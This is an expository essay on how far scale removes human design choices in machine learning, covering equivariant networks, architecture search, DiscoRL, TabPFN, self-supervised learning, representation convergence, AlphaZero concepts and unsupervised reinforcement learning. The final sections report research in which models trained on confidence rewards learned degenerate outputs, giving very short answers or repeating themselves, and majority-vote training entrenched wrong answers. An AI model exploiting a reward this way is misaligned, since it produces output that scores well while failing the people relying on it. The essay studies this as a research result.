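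| Design | Built-in geometry | Exponent for compute | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which turning doesn't change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | more detailed shapes that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

The plain network would need about 690 times the compute to match the improvement that eSEN gets from ten times the compute. The advantage also grew when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training in hours instead of FLOPs.

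Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's attempts to teach the plain network about symmetry didn't change its rate. When they trained it 100 times over on 1% of the data, adding rotated copies stopped it from memorising the examples, but its exponent only returned to about 0.14. Adding a penalty for answers that don't turn with the molecule didn't change the exponent for compute either, and took six times as much computation. They conclude that researchers should not leave a network to discover basic symmetries by itself, especially at large scale.

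The two studies agree that equivariant networks gain more from additional training data, but they disagree about compute and model size. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found better compute exponents for equivariant designs, while Brehmer and colleagues found no clear difference. For model size, the ordinary network had the higher exponent in Brehmer and colleagues' collision experiments (0.909, against 0.348 for the equivariant network) but the lower one in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecule experiments (0.28, against 0.39 to 0.82 for the equivariant designs).

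Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that the tasks aren't directly comparable. The models they compared also differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC lets four atoms jointly determine each message, which may be why it improves faster than EGNN. When they let eSEN use more detailed shapes, its exponent improved, even though both versions respect rotations. So their results probably reflect, in part, the value of describing geometry in more detail. Brehmer and colleagues isolated symmetry better, but on only one task.

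Even the plain network in the molecular study had a built-in graph, a list of which atoms exchange information. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had found ordinary transformers unstable on this task, but *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) argues that transformers can do without that graph. Researchers therefore still disagree about how much chemistry needs to be built into a network for molecules.

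The best-known program without built-in rotational symmetry is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from an equivariant design, which builds the symmetry into the network, and chose an ordinary design trained with rotated copies of the data. This shows that a leading scientific program can manage without the built-in version, though not how the two designs would compare at other scales. People still supplied the assumption that rotation doesn't matter when they added the rotated copies, so the result doesn't show that the program discovered the symmetry without help.

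### Searching for a design

A program can also choose the network's design. In *architecture search*, it proposes designs, trains them, measures their accuracy on held-back data and uses the scores to propose better ones. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google popularised the idea in 2016 with a network that learned to write descriptions of other networks. People still choose the training data, the scoring method and the *search space*, which is the set of designs the program may propose. They usually define this space by listing building blocks, such as a few filter sizes, and the ways to connect them.

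The choice of search space can affect results more than the choice of search method. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that picking neural network designs at random from search spaces defined by people was competitive with leading search methods on two standard benchmarks. If most designs in a space are good, much of the success is due to the people who decided which designs to include.

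A search also can't find anything outside its space. An automated search produced the basic design of EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, but a program that only rearranges convolutions could never have produced a vision transformer. In a comparison by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a large EfficientNet scored 88.4% on ImageNet after 12,300 core-days of training (a core-day is one processor core working for a day), while their largest vision transformer scored 88.55% after 2,500. The training methods differed as well as the architectures, so these figures don't measure the value of architecture search.

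A broader search space would contain more surprising designs, but also far more bad ones. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program can safely choose among 100 million models, but their calculation covers only the number of held-back examples needed, not the cost of training the models.

### Learning how to learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning also needs an *update rule*, which turns an agent's experience into changes in its internal numbers. People have mostly designed these rules by hand. Many involve a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) called it an open question whether a program could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

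Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind returned to that question in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their program, DiscoRL, works roughly as follows:

1. Start a *meta-network* with random settings. It takes an agent's predictions and rewards and calculates the objective on which the agent should train.
2. Let many agents learn at the same time, each in its own environment, with the same meta-network.
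3. Measure how well the agents do, and calculate which small change to the meta-network would have made them do better.
4. Make that change and repeat.

At first the agents followed what amounted to a random rule. They also made extra predictions to which the researchers had assigned no meaning. By the end, these predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be, although nobody had told the program that either would be useful to predict.

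The researchers used 57 Atari games to find a rule, then tested it on two other collections of games that were not used to find it. Next they added those collections to the training set, for a total of 103 environments, and tested the resulting rule on three more games, including the dungeon game NetHack. They report that the discovered rules matched or beat the state of the art on several benchmarks, and that performance improved with the number and variety of training environments. These are the developers' own results, but they are what we would expect from Sutton's essay.

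People still chose the games, and each game has a score that defines success. They also decided that an agent would consist of a policy (its way of choosing actions) and predictions, and they wrote the procedure that improves the meta-network. These choices are far less specific than an update rule; for example, someone can choose NetHack without knowing which predictions would help an agent play it.

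The search method can also introduce assumptions. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods, including evolution and language models that propose code, because there had been little comparison between them. Evolution can start from random settings, but a language model is trained on many algorithms by human researchers, so its proposals start from human ideas even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

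### A prior made of artificial tables

TabPFN is a program for predicting a missing column in a table, such as a diagnosis from test results. Normally someone has to choose a method, tune it and decide what to do about gaps in the data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a transformer to do all this by itself. They trained it on about 100 million artificial tables, which a generator produced like this:

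1. Pick a size, a number of columns and a level of difficulty at random.
2. Draw a random causal graph, which determines which quantities influence which others.
3. Feed random numbers into the graph. Each link transforms them, for example with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds some noise.
4. Pick some points in the graph as columns and another as the answer, then hide the answer in some of the rows.

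Having learned to fill in the hidden answers, the transformer can take a real table with some known answers and predict the others in one pass, without further training. This approximates Bayesian prediction with the generator as the prior. TabPFN's prior gives more weight to patterns that its generator produces often, whereas Solomonoff's gives more weight to patterns with short programs.

On real classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. Hollmann and colleagues scored each method from 0 for the worst on a table to 1 for the best. After tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost, a leading decision-tree method, averaged 0.822. This scoring can make small differences look large, because the worst method gets 0 even if it is nearly as accurate as the best.

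The lead may not extend to every subject. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports that older methods do as well as models of this type on medical predictions. The limit on dataset size has risen. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, recommends version 2.5 for up to 50,000 rows and claims that its technology now handles 10 million.

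TabPFN's transformer learned to deal with missing values without a hand-written rule, because the researchers included them in the artificial tables. But people wrote the generator that produced those tables, including the kinds of link it can use. They also designed the network so that the order of the rows and columns makes no difference. TabPFN therefore depends heavily on human assumptions, but its designers chose them once for a huge variety of tables, whereas an analyst used to choose them for each table.

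### Which choices remain

A network trained on enough images can learn which parts of an image are neighbours, so people do not have to build that in, and no other human decision had to take its place. This is the clearest case of scale removing a human choice. But people still chose the categories, because the network learned from labelled images, with about 18,000 categories in the largest collection.

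More often, people still make a choice, but a different one. They select games instead of writing an update rule, or design a generator of tables instead of picking a method for a table. How much this supports the claim that people must specify the patterns depends on what they need to know to make the new choice. AlphaFold 3 trains on rotated copies of molecules, and making those copies requires knowing the exact symmetry that the network should learn. Designing DiscoRL didn't require comparable knowledge of the predictions it discovered, so it is better evidence against the claim than AlphaFold 3.

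The force-field results are the best evidence here that human knowledge can remain valuable at scale, and even become more valuable, but they don't show a limit to how far networks without it can improve. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's formula includes a term for error that no amount of data or model size can remove, and they estimate this error at about zero for all four designs, including the plain network. Within the range they tested, the network without built-in symmetry needed much more compute to improve, but it kept improving.

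## Self-supervised models: what people still choose, and whether different models agree

The vision transformers still needed labelled photographs. Self-supervised learning does without the labels, usually through one of three exercises.

Most language models practise *next-token prediction*. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss for a text x₁, x₂, … is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions t.

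Nobody tells the model which facts or grammatical rules matter, but the loss weights all tokens equally. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 4.61 if the model gave it 1/100. The correct year in a history book therefore adds the same amount as a correct comma if the model gave each a probability of 1/100.

*Masked prediction* hides tokens throughout the text and lets the model see what comes before and after them:

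L = −Σ log p(xₜ | the visible tokens), summed over the hidden positions t.

Google trained BERT, its 2018 language model, with 15% of the tokens hidden. For pictures, engineers often hide around 75% of the patches and measure the squared error of the rebuilt pixels. Neighbouring patches are so alike that a network could fill small gaps by copying, so it learns useful patterns only when most of the picture is missing.

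For *contrastive learning*, let a and b be the codes of two altered copies of the same picture, and let s measure how similar two codes are. Then

L = −log( e^(s(a,b)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s(a,bⱼ)/τ) ),

where the sum runs over b and the codes of other pictures, and τ is a number the engineer sets. Suppose τ is 0.5, the true match has a similarity of 0.9 and there is one other picture, with a similarity of 0.1. The fraction is 6.05/(6.05 + 1.22) = 0.83, so the loss is 0.18. Training lowers it by pulling the matching codes together and pushing the others away.

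### The alterations decide what the model ignores

To make the copies, engineers usually crop the picture at random and change its colours. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so without the colour changes a network could match them by colour and never learn what the picture shows. In 2020, Ting Chen and colleagues at Google developed a contrastive method called SimCLR and found that adding colour changes to the crops raised accuracy on ImageNet from about a third to more than half.

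Training a model to ignore colour changes works well for dogs, whose breed is the same in warm and cold light, but badly for flowers, because colour may be the main difference between two species. In 2020, Tete Xiao and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a network produces several codes, each keeping one kind of information that the others discard. A later task can then use the code that kept colour, but someone still has to list the alterations used in training.

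In 2021, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed the ideal case of such training by dividing the hidden factors behind a picture into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they sometimes do. They proved that a contrastive learner with enough data ends up with a code that contains all of the content and none of the style, provided that different factors always produce different pictures, every style factor changes in some of the pairs, and the code has the right size. This holds even if the content influences the style. The theorem guarantees that the code captures the content as a block, but not that it separates the factors inside it.

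So the engineer chooses patterns only by specifying what to ignore, and the learner finds everything else. For example, someone who shifts the colours of training images has decided that colour doesn't matter, but needn't know what the remaining content is.

With enough data, even this choice may matter less. In 2024 Théo Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model from Meta, with cropping as the only alteration and still got strong results when the dataset was large. They argued that the other alterations help mainly by making a small dataset more varied. That fits Sutton's prediction, although cropping still builds in the assumption that part of a picture should get much the same code as the whole.

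### Text, tokens and 17 billion photographs

A language model trained without labels still learns from text that people thought worth writing. Writers rarely mention that a sheep is white, because readers assume it, but they do mention black ones. How often something appears in the text therefore reflects what people find interesting as well as what is common. Developers then choose which text to train on. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes.

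Tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens, is an encoding choice. The usual algorithm starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair, so nobody picks the tokens one by one. The resulting tokens can make some patterns harder to find. If a tokeniser cuts 1234 into 123 and 4 but keeps 567 whole, digits from the same column of a sum no longer line up. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse showed in 2024 that OpenAI's models of the time added more accurately when commas forced the tokeniser to group digits in threes from the right.

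DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, shows how much selection can go into a model trained without labels. Its developers started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and built the training set in three parts:

1. They grouped the pictures automatically, using codes from the older DINOv2, and sampled evenly across the groups so that common subjects wouldn't dominate. This left about 1.7 billion pictures.
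2. They searched the pool for pictures that resembled those in datasets they had chosen for their relevance to later tasks.
3. They added existing research collections, including ImageNet.

In the developers' comparison, neither the automatic grouping nor the search was best on every test, and the mixture did better than either. The grouping needed no labels, but it relied on DINOv2's measure of which pictures are alike. DINOv2's developers had trained it on pictures retrieved for their resemblance to chosen datasets, so human choices can influence a model through its predecessor.

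The developers also had to decide what counted as progress. During long training runs, the network kept getting better at classifying whole pictures, but its description of small regions, which matters for tracing outlines, got worse. The original loss did not reveal this problem, and the developers noticed it because they were also testing the network on tasks that interested them. They then added a term to the loss that kept the similarities between regions close to those in an earlier version of the network.

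### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These choices would matter much less if good models ended up with the same description of the world whatever their makers chose. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that they do in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. On this view, photographs and sentences are like the shadows in Plato's cave, both produced by one world, and models trained on either converge on the same statistical model of that world.

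They suggest three causes. A model that has to solve more tasks has fewer ways to solve them all. A larger model is more likely to find the best solution if there is one. And deep networks tend towards the simple solutions among those that fit.

They also worked out an idealised case. Consider a contrastive learner that treats two observations as a match if they occur close together in time. It ends up with codes whose similarity is, apart from a constant,

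log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ).

Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of time windows and occur together in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in only 0.01%. The ratio is 0.005/0.0001 = 50, so their similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. Two unrelated events have a similarity of log 1 = 0. Now suppose one model is trained only on pictures and another only on words. If each event has exactly one picture and exactly one word, the probabilities are the same for both models, so they learn the same similarities.

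Real observations don't all carry the same information. Huh and colleagues grant that language may not convey the experience of a total eclipse and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. The proof also groups observations by when they occur, whereas in methods such as SimCLR the engineer determines the grouping by choosing the alterations. If two engineers choose different alterations, P(a, b) changes, and the same mathematics implies that their models should differ.

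### Two measures of agreement

To test the hypothesis, researchers need to compare models whose codes have different lengths and unrelated axes. They therefore compare relations between items. *Nearest-neighbour overlap* takes the k items closest to each item in either model and calculates the average share that the two lists have in common. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all the similarities at once. For each model it makes a table K of the similarities between every pair of items, after shifting the codes so that their average is zero, and then compares the two tables as if they were long lists of numbers:

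CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (|K₁| |K₂|).

Here ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |K| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale. When each code is a single number, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the codes. Suppose three models place six pictures on a line:

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Bus | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
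| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Model C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, so their overlap for k = 1 is 1. But the animals and vehicles have swapped places in B, and the CKA is only 0.26. The pictures are in the same order in models A and C, which gives a CKA of 0.91, but in C the cat is closest to the car and the bus is closest to the apple. Only the dog and the pear keep their nearest neighbours, so the overlap is 0.33. Two groups of researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same models are alike if one group used CKA and the other used neighbour overlap.

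Huh and colleagues mostly used neighbour overlap to compare models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, although neither kind had been trained on the other's kind of data. The highest overlap was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot.

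### Does agreement grow with capability?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models might look more alike without being so. The first is width. If a model uses thousands of numbers to describe each of only 1,024 pictures, each picture's code tends to be similar mainly to itself. Any two such models then have similar tables of similarities between pictures, so CKA is well above zero even for random codes. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance. Width affects neighbour overlap much less, because the overlap expected by chance for k neighbours among n pictures is k/(n − 1), or about 1% with k = 10 and 1,024 pictures.

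To correct for this, they shuffle the captions, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times, set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, and rescale so that perfect agreement is still 1.

Across 204 pairs of a vision and a language model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this calibration. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, which they call the Aristotelian view. The remaining correlation of 0.45 suggests that the global trend largely, but not completely, disappears.

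Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration itself can remove a trend. Suppose a small language model scores 0.40 with a shuffled threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 and 0.20/0.70 = 0.29, so the larger model seems less aligned. This correction would be fair if chance had contributed that much to the larger model's score. But the threshold comes from the pair of layers that scores highest by chance, which may not be the pair with the highest real score.

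They measured how consistently CKA rises with language-model size, where 1 means that it always rises and −1 that it always falls:

| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the score grew faster than the threshold. Shi and colleagues also compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had. In those comparisons, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

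That seems right, but their results also raise problems for the other side. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each contributed only three sizes, too few to establish any trend. The trends also depended heavily on how the activations were prepared. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values. For BLOOMZ at the middle layers, leaving out this step changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. If such a step can reverse even the local trend, neither trend is firm evidence that models converge as they improve.

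Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the local agreement itself. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. Among millions, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make, so their choices differ even though both are sensible. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap held steady when the researchers instead set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection. They also found that the gain in agreement from better language models levels off for recent ones.

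Part of this fall comes from the change of scale, as Shi and colleagues point out, since ten neighbours out of millions is a far stricter test than ten out of a thousand. But this doesn't explain all of it. When they went from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starts hardly changed. So models can agree on fine detail, but vision and language models don't. Koepke and colleagues seem to be right that these two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the contents differently.

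*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some global agreement remains. Its method connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that two models share, ignoring their lengths. By this measure, agreement still rises with capability after calibration, but it weakens when the lengths must match too. In the example with six pictures, models A and B share three of their five links: dog to cat, car to bus, and apple to pear. All three join nearest neighbours, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in real models did too, so the measure adds little evidence that models agree on the larger arrangement.

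### Untrained models that agree

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions with random settings. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design the models share, and that training makes the models less similar.

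Usama and Chang didn't calibrate the CKA scores against shuffled data, and the scores could be high simply because these models use well over a thousand numbers per problem for only 800 problems. That can't explain why neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592, against 0.435). A simpler possibility is that untrained networks do little more than scramble their input, so problems with similar wording or length get similar codes in all of them. The average of 0.612 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other scores for the same trained models, which are 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones. The choice of layers probably accounts for much of the difference, since the average was 0.875 in the layers before the models' answers seemed to become fixed and 0.274 in the later ones.

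Those scores for easy and hard problems pose another difficulty for the Platonic hypothesis, because the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics problems allow few correct methods, so the models that succeed have to resemble each other. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it independently.

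### What agreement would show

Although shared architecture can make two language models similar before training, it can hardly explain why a vision model and a language model agree on neighbours. An untrained network has no information about which caption belongs to which photograph. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to measure how much similarity appears without the right pairing, and the neighbour overlap remained after they corrected for it.

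That leaves the world and the people who describe it, which are much harder to separate. Wikipedia's editors choose a photograph because it shows the subject of the article, and they write a caption that names it, so both models may have learned what people like to point out. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single code, agree more on common words than on rare ones. They attribute the difference to statistical noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. If so, models agree most on what people write about most, and they could keep disagreeing for a long time about a real feature of the world that nobody mentions. Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that researchers tend to build systems meant to resemble people, which would make the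 systems resemble each other.

Their best evidence for a common source in the world comes from colours. They worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur near each other in small photographs, and did the same with colour words in text. Both gave roughly the arrangement people perceive. People took the photographs and wrote the texts, but presumably nobody chose pictures to put orange next to red. Models trained on recordings that no one aimed or selected, such as those from a camera on a drifting buoy, would be a cleaner test.

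Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish that the models are right. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) borrow an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a model's internal state occurs whenever there is a dog, but also when there is a horse in poor light, its occurrence alone doesn't settle whether it stands for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses. Two models with the same confusion would agree perfectly. Landau and Keren propose looking at what the rest of the system does with the state, and how that contributes to success or failure at a task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that it is unclear what representations would converge to, because the "reality" in Huh and colleagues' proof is a series of events with certain probabilities, not a representation.

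Dunietz's claim depends less on whether the models have found reality than on whether an engineer had to tell them what to look for. That seems unnecessary for broad categories. A text-only model and a picture-only model put many of the same things together, even though nobody gave them a common list of subjects. This resembles the result for very clear groups in nested clustering. But finer distinctions, such as whether two photographs of the same car in different poses should count as close, depend on the alterations, the captions and the selection of the data, and people still choose most of those.

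## Training experiments without human-provided answers

Models that learn from photographs and captions also learn from the choices of the people who made them. A program that learns a game by playing against itself doesn't need such material. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, received the rules of chess and the conditions for winning, but no human games. It began with a neural network with random settings that gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Training then repeated three steps:

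1. Search several moves ahead, using the network's outputs to decide which lines to explore.
2. Play a move that the search favours, and continue until the game ends.
3. Adjust the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

The search usually finds slightly better moves than the network would alone, so the network can keep improving by imitating them, without anyone labeling moves as good or bad.

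*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the trained network. AlphaZero had no human games to copy and wasn't rewarded for playing like a person, so it presumably learned these concepts because they are useful in chess. This is cleaner evidence than the agreement between vision and language models, which could come from the people who chose the pictures and wrote the captions. But searching for known human concepts can't reveal unfamiliar ones that the network may have learned.

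### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They assumed that each concept is a direction in the network's activations. In any position, AlphaZero's search contains a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a rejected one. The researchers looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries such that, roughly,

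v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The vector then measures something that is more present in AlphaZero's preferred plan, and nobody has to name it beforehand. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

This produced far too many candidates, so Schut and colleagues filtered them:

- **Late learning.** They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.
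- **Teachability.** For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement for a suitable student removed 97.6% of the concepts.
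- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both the teachability and novelty filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

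| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for White's queen sacrifice a few moves later to succeed, when it would otherwise have lost.

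The scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, that mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have tested this.

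People selected heavily among the concepts, but their criteria were general. They wanted concepts that would help another player and were rare in human games, and they could test for both without knowing what the concepts were. The queen sacrifice came from AlphaZero, whose designers had specified only the rules and what counts as a win.

### Rewards without an answer key

Most questions people ask a language model have no clear test of success. Reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* therefore uses problems whose answers a program can check. For example, the model writes several attempts at a maths problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known one. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. People don't have to write out the reasoning, but they usually still have to collect the problems and answers.

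*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) points out that getting answers from humans becomes very expensive, and eventually infeasible, as models reach expert level. It divides the alternatives into *intrinsic* rewards, which come from the model's own outputs, and *external* rewards, which come from other sources.

| Type | Source of the reward | What earns a reward |
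|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | agreement | giving the answer that is most common among several attempts |
| Intrinsic | confidence | giving high probabilities to the tokens in the response |
| External | unlabelled text | predicting correctly how a document continues |
| External | a check that is easier than the problem | a program that runs correctly, or a proof that a proof checker accepts |

### How a majority vote can entrench a mistake

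Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. A majority vote will usually reward the wrong one. He and colleagues analyse training that maximises

expected reward − β × KL divergence from a reference model.

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If p is the share of the majority answer, its new share is

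p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39, so each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 7.39.

| Round | Odds of the wrong answer | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 11.1 to 1 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 81.9 to 1 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 605 to 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

These figures follow from the paper's formula if the model from each round becomes the reference model for the next and training finds the best solution in every round. If the original model remained the reference, the wrong answer's share would stop at 91.7%. A real update goes only part of the way to the best solution, and one that went a tenth of the way would raise the share from 60% to just 63.2%. The main experiments left out the KL term, so β = 0.5 does not describe them.

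The direction of the change doesn't depend on these details. He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's share approaches 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes some progress. They tested this on four maths problems, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The most common answers started with shares of 7% to 15%, because the other attempts were scattered over many answers. After 50 updates, their shares were 98.5% to 99.8%.

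Chance affects the result more when the vote includes fewer attempts. With eight attempts, the number used in the main experiments, the right answer in the example above would win the first vote outright about 17% of the time. He and colleagues also extend the argument to rewards for confidence, but they only sketch the proof for these.

### Rising and falling accuracy

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems with a majority-vote reward. At first the model matched or beat a copy trained with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, because its attempts increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

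Changing the settings mostly changed when the model collapsed. It collapsed within 180 updates with 32 attempts per vote, and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it completed one pass through all the problems without collapsing, but even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 updates.

Different measures of confidence led to different failures. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learned to give very short answers. Other rewards averaged confidence over the tokens. The models raised that average by repeating themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict.

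The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training on wrong answers could still help the model solve other problems. He et al. trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the attempt with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Its most confident attempts at those two were usually right, so becoming more decisive helped.

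Small datasets also prevented the collapse. Over 600 updates, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more did not. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without otherwise changing much. Even when they chose 32 training problems on which almost every initial majority vote was wrong, the model improved on two sets of competition problems. They therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of problems just before it solves them.

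He et al. conclude that intrinsic rewards can't consistently take a model beyond what it already knows. One result in their appendix fits this conclusion less well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Before training, the majority answer among 1,024 attempts was right 50.8% of the time. If training only made those majority answers more common, single attempts could not exceed 50.8%, but after training they were right 68.1% of the time.

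The theorem applies to one problem at a time, but a network uses the same weights for all problems, so what it learns on one can change the vote on another. That could explain the gain. But the gain is about five problems, and there is a specific reason to distrust results from this model.

### Random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for incorrect answers also produced large gains.

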